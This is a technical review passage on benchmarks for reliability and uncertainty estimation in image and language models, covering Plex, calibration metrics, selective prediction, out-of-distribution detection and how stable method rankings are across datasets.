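Distribution shift has the weakest counterpart in text generation. Tran and colleagues could choose test images that differed in a particular way from the ones they had used for finetuning, but outsiders seldom know what text a language model was trained on. AbstentionBench's questions about recent events come closest to testing distribution shift, because their correct answers have changed since training. The more accurate models tended to abstain less well on these questions.

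ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that calibration varies considerably between subjects, but one subject may simply be harder than another. Their own questions are all in English. A better test of language shift would put the same questions in several languages, so that any change in calibration came from the language and not from the content.

Data on human disagreement is also missing for free text. In some datasets, many people label the same pair of sentences, but they choose from a short list of labels, as in the image datasets. Tomov and colleagues therefore had to use Wikipedia counts in place of human opinion. Active learning is missing too, since ProbabilityBench varies how many examples a model gets but does not use the model's uncertainty to choose which examples people label next.

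AbstentionBench checks whether a model abstained and whether its other answers were correct, but does not measure how confident it was in each one. A hospital or a comment moderator needs a confidence score for every answer to know how accuracy changes as people review 1%, 5% or 20% of the cases. A long answer needs more than one score, because it may contain a single doubtful claim among many correct ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) evaluates uncertainty in such answers.

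The most serious gap is that the text tests used different models. Plex has scores for calibration, abstention, unfamiliar classes, label uncertainty and few-shot learning from one pretrained network. For text, the results on stated confidence come from GPT-5 and its contemporaries, those on ambiguity from older or smaller models, and those on few-shot probabilities from GPT-5.6 and Jev. A company choosing a language model can't yet look up how one current model does on all these tasks.

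## Do the tasks agree, and can one score stand for them all?

The tasks agree in part. Among the Plex image models, those that did better in pretraining were also better at recognising new classes, learning from a few examples and handling shifted images. Calibration did not follow this pattern. A model can therefore have a higher average score over all the tasks even though its confidence is less trustworthy.

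### What pretraining loss predicted

Tran and colleagues tested whether pretraining alone could predict a model's reliability. They compared each model's loss on held-out pretraining images, a measure of how badly it predicts their labels, with its average result on each metric. The correlation with open-set AUROC had an absolute value of 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line. The correlation with selective prediction was weaker, and pretraining loss did not predict expected calibration error (ECE) or calibration AUROC well.

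Tran and colleagues infer that detecting new classes may depend more on good predictions than on good uncertainty estimates. But this relation does not hold across pretraining datasets. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected Places365 scenes better than models pretrained on JFT, even though the JFT models classified ImageNet better.

The training loss gave similar results. In the table, a value of −1 would mean that the score rises in a perfect straight line as the loss falls.

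| Score | Loss on JFT | Loss on ImageNet | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.977 | −0.566 | −0.494 | −0.517 |
| Uncertainty | −0.762 | 0.038 | 0.173 | −0.271 |
| Robustness | −0.973 | −0.957 | −0.909 | −0.965 |
| Adaptation | −0.982 | 0.440 | −0.376 | −0.360 |

A model's fit to ImageNet predicted its robustness well but was almost unrelated to its uncertainty score. Tran and colleagues conclude that the capacity to fit a large dataset is one of the most essential ingredients of reliability. Model size could also explain the JFT results, because larger networks fit JFT better and do better on most tasks. A better fit to JFT would then predict better scores without causing them.

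### Correlations among a few related models

The Plex paper doesn't say how many models went into these correlations. Its main table of open-set results has 12 image models pretrained on JFT, but they come from only seven kinds of pretraining. Models with the same pretraining differ only in finetuning, so they add no new pretraining losses.

If the correlation of −0.762 came from seven independent models, its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.96 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be close to zero. The interval for −0.977 would be much narrower, from −1.00 to −0.85. But the Plex models are not independent, since several share a design and differ mainly in size.

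These correlations can be unstable. Across the small, base and large Plex models, the correlation between calibration AUROC and AUROC for detecting Places365 scenes is 0.97 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the new classes, the correlation between calibration AUROC and detection AUROC is −0.82. With only three models, unrelated, normally distributed scores would produce a correlation of at least 0.97 in either direction about 16% of the time.

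### Why a better classifier can rank its mistakes worse

The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 arises because the large model had a lower calibration AUROC (89.2%) than the base model (93.6%). Calibration AUROC can fall when a model corrects its easier mistakes, so the large model's confidence isn't necessarily less useful.

Suppose the base model makes 160 mistakes on the test set. Of these, 128 are on blurred images, and each has lower confidence than 98% of the correct answers. The other 32 are on misleading images, and each has lower confidence than only 76% of the correct answers. The calibration AUROC is the average of these percentages over all 160 mistakes, which is 93.6%. If the large model corrects 80 of the mistakes on blurred images and changes nothing else, 48 mistakes on blurred images and 32 on misleading images remain, and the calibration AUROC falls to 89.2%.

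Chance could also explain much of the fall. The large model makes fewer than 100 mistakes on CIFAR-10, so its calibration AUROC has a margin of error of at least four points either way.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that rounding is another possible cause. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994. If there are two classes and a network's raw score for the first is 18 or 25 higher than for the second, the probability of the first class is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. A mistake with a gap of 18 therefore gets the same confidence as a correct answer with a gap of 25, although the raw scores had correctly ranked the mistake lower.

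For a Vision Transformer with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers lowered calibration AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%, a drop twice as large as the difference between the two Plex models. It is unclear whether rounding affected Plex, but it is most likely to affect very confident models. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers, or applying temperature scaling before converting outputs to probabilities.

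### The pattern across 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from public collections. Calibration AUROC and ECE agreed moderately across all of them. A higher AUROC tended to go with a lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.44.

Within families, the correlation could be strong in either direction. It was −0.74 for 33 ResNets, so the networks that ranked their mistakes better were also better calibrated, but 0.76 for 28 XCiTs, a family of vision transformers in which better ranking went with worse calibration. The correlation of ECE with accuracy or model size was also strong within most families, with either sign, but close to zero across all the classifiers. A clear pattern in one family could therefore fail to hold in another, and the Plex image models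 are all from one family.

Some changes did improve both measures. The largest gains came from distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, usually improved calibration AUROC as well as ECE. It can improve AUROC because it can change the order of a model's confidences, though only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has raw scores of 4 and 3 for two classes and very low scores for the rest, which gives a confidence of 73%. Another has a score of 3 for one class and 0 for nine others, which gives 69%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 raises these to 88% and 98%, so the second image now ranks higher.

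Monte Carlo dropout made the classifiers worse at ranking their mistakes and at abstaining, but it did well at detecting new classes in a companion study by the same team.

### How Plex's overall score is built

Tran and colleagues combine their results into one reliability score. They rescale each metric to run from 0 to 100, with higher values better, and take the plain average of 139 metrics for images or 54 for text. An ECE of 2.5%, for example, becomes 97.5. For log loss with $K$ classes, a perfect prediction gets 100 and an even guess gets 0:

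$$\text{score}=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{\ln K}\right).$$

The rescaling affects how much each metric can change the average. Halving an ECE of 2.5% adds 1.25 points to that metric but only 0.009 points to the overall image score. Log loss can change the average far more, because a confidently wrong model does worse than an even guess and so scores below zero. On the Indian eye scans, Plex's log loss of 0.45 would become 35 points, and the dropout ensemble's 0.92 would become −33 unless the score is cut off at zero.

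The number of metrics in each area also affects the overall score. The few-shot tests use nine datasets and four different numbers of examples, so a metric computed for every combination adds 36 results to the average. An unmodified image network scored 84.65 for adaptation, 91.13 for prediction and 92.71 for uncertainty, and its overall score was 85.99. These scores imply that adaptation has about 80% of the weight. The correlation of −0.977 between JFT loss and the overall score therefore mostly reflects the correlation of −0.982 between JFT loss and the adaptation score.

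A simple example shows how such weights can decide a comparison. Suppose a suite has eight accuracy metrics and two uncertainty metrics:

| | Each accuracy metric | Each uncertainty metric | Plain average of ten metrics | Equal weight for each area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 70 | 79.6 | 76 |
| Model B | 80 | 76 | 79.2 | 78 |

Model A scores higher than model B if accuracy has more than 75% of the weight, and lower if accuracy has less. The plain average gives accuracy 80% of the weight only because the suite's designers included more tests of it.

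The same reversal occurs in the Plex results. The mixture-of-experts model scored higher overall than the unmodified network (86.76 against 85.99), although it was worse at both prediction and uncertainty. Weighting the three areas equally would put the unmodified network ahead, 89.50 to 89.41.

Equal weights would also suit some users better than others. They would give learning from a few examples a third of the score, even for a hospital with thousands of labelled scans. Tran and colleagues also publish the scores for each area, so users can apply weights that suit their own work.

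### One score for one purpose

Jaeger and colleagues defend a single score for the narrower purpose of preventing unnoticed mistakes. They argue that research on abstention, detecting mistakes and detecting new classes all has this purpose but uses incompatible tests. Their preferred measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is like the area under the accuracy-rejection curve but averages error rates instead of accuracies.

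AURC has the advantage of accounting for a method's effect on accuracy. ConfidNet, which adds a small network trained to predict whether the classifier is right, had a better calibration AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, dropout's AURC was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet, so the predictions accepted with dropout contained fewer mistakes on average.

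When Jaeger and colleagues tested many confidence scores on six datasets under several kinds of shift, no method from the literature beat the highest class probability across the full range. The Mahalanobis distance, which had done so well at detecting new classes in Plex, shows why. These are AURCs for a pretrained Vision Transformer finetuned on CIFAR-100, so lower is better:

| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
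|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of a known class | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |

The distance helped only with the new classes. Someone who chose it based on an open-set test would, on average, miss more than twice as many of the classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of a known class.

AURC can still mislead users who need a particular accuracy. Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with a smaller Vision Transformer that had lower accuracy and a worse AURC. The transformer exceeded 95% accuracy whenever it classified fewer than half of the ImageNet images, while EfficientNet never reached 95%, however many it rejected. AURC also gives too much weight to confident mistakes, as Traub and colleagues pointed out.

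### Who chooses the tests

A common objection to suites is that the people who build a model also choose the tests. Tran and colleagues created both Plex and its suite, and they used the same metrics to compare possible ingredients and to report the final result, so the suite is not a fresh test of the combination they chose. Ray and Srivastava also chose the tests for their own prototype method. They criticise studies that use too few datasets, but most of their own tests use a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with three training runs for each method.

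To its credit, Plex reports many results that its models did not win, including those on American eye scans and toxic comments. Outsiders can also run their own comparisons. Galil and colleagues found that 18 Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a higher calibration AUROC on ImageNet than the large Plex model, which scored 87.7%. The best reached 88.5% with fewer parameters, and two of the 18 were versions of the small transformer. This is only one metric on one dataset, but Plex was meant to do well on that metric.

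### What the models may already have seen

Outsiders can't search JFT's 4 billion images for pictures that also appear in the tests, or for classes that a test treats as new, because the dataset is private. The ImageNet-21K versions of Plex offer a partial check, since their data are public. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the ImageNet-21K version had an open-set AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.954 for the JFT version, so most of the performance doesn't depend on private images.

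But public data can also overlap with the tests. For *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting new classes, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) had to remove 1,203 images from one test collection and 1,305 from another because they overlapped with the known classes. In the benchmark's first version, some classes used as training examples of unfamiliar images also appeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

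One of the new collections in OpenOOD contains 980 classes selected from ImageNet-21K. These are new to a network trained only on ImageNet, but a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already learned their labels. A good score from the pretrained network would still be useful to someone whose unfamiliar inputs are everyday objects, though it would be little evidence that the network could detect a type of defect that had never been photographed.

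Tuning can also leak information about a test. Many earlier studies chose a detector's settings on the test images, so OpenOOD provides separate unfamiliar images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. For the eye scans, Tran and colleagues chose their settings using only familiar data. This is stricter than the second round of the RETINA study, in which Band and colleagues used some Indian scans to choose settings. Both designs are legitimate. Tuning only on familiar data estimates what happens if the change of country is a surprise, while tuning with some Indian scans estimates what happens if the hospital can prepare for it.

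### Tests that have become too easy

On some datasets, strong models no longer differ enough to compare. When the known classes came from CIFAR-10 and the new ones were house numbers, all 12 large image models in the Plex table had an AUROC between 0.995 and 0.997. Such a test hardly affects how models compare on a plain average, because it adds nearly the same amount to every model's score. It can distort an average of ranks more, because a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1 if no other model lies in between. Tran and colleagues used average ranks to compare Plex's ingredients.

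Suites can replace easy tests with harder ones, as Tran and colleagues did with ImageNet ReaL-H. OpenOOD separates new classes that resemble the known ones from those that look very different, and leaves out older test collections whose visible artefacts made detection trivial. It also has a version in which blurred or redrawn images of known classes count as familiar. Every method Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse on this version.

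### Whether rankings carry over

OpenOOD covers about 40 methods, and none of them was best on every dataset. The table gives the AUROC for four detectors applied to ordinary networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, similar new classes | CIFAR-10, very different | ImageNet, similar new classes | ImageNet, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
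| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |

ASH, which discards most of the network's weaker internal signals, was the worst of these four on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to similar training images, was the best on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it did worse than the highest class probability when the new classes were similar to the training classes.

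Which method works better also depends on the type of network. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance scored 58.7% on similar new classes, against 80.3% for the highest class probability. With the large pretrained network in the Plex study, the Mahalanobis distance did much better than the highest class probability. Pretrained features probably describe unfamiliar objects better than features learned from CIFAR-100 alone.

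Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether rankings of methods are stable. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout with deep ensembles on four real datasets that require numerical predictions. On the energy dataset, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 training examples, and ensembles were almost certainly better with 200. On the concrete dataset, it was unclear which method was better at most training sizes. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) tested uncertainty measures for language models that grade answers and found that the ranking of the measures by stability changed little between questions but considerably between models.

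*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) found much more agreement. It scored estimates of data and knowledge uncertainty against reference values and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Across experimental conditions, W was at least 0.93 for data uncertainty and 0.81 for knowledge uncertainty. Between datasets, it was 0.78 for knowledge uncertainty. The results can differ because this study kept the purpose of each estimate fixed, whereas a suite uses the same confidence score for several purposes. Even within the Shifts weather task, the best measure for finding errors was not the best for finding shift.

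A benchmark's design can also create differences between methods that would disappear if the benchmark were repeated. Klüttermann et al. (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, studied seven algorithms for finding unusual data. The algorithms' average ranks ranged only from 3.37 to 4.88, and about a third of the time a benchmark's result would be off by more than 0.34 ranks. The choice of settings and the number of datasets caused more of this uncertainty than random seeds or the choice of metric. Adding datasets or tuning every method equally well may therefore improve the reliability of a suite's rankings more than adding another metric.

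*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-examined published comparisons of whether vision models make the same mistakes and found that many of the reported differences were not statistically reliable. It recommends a confidence interval for every score and a test of how stable the ranking is. The Plex tables give most scores to three decimal places without a margin of error, so readers can't tell which small gaps between methods would reappear after retraining.
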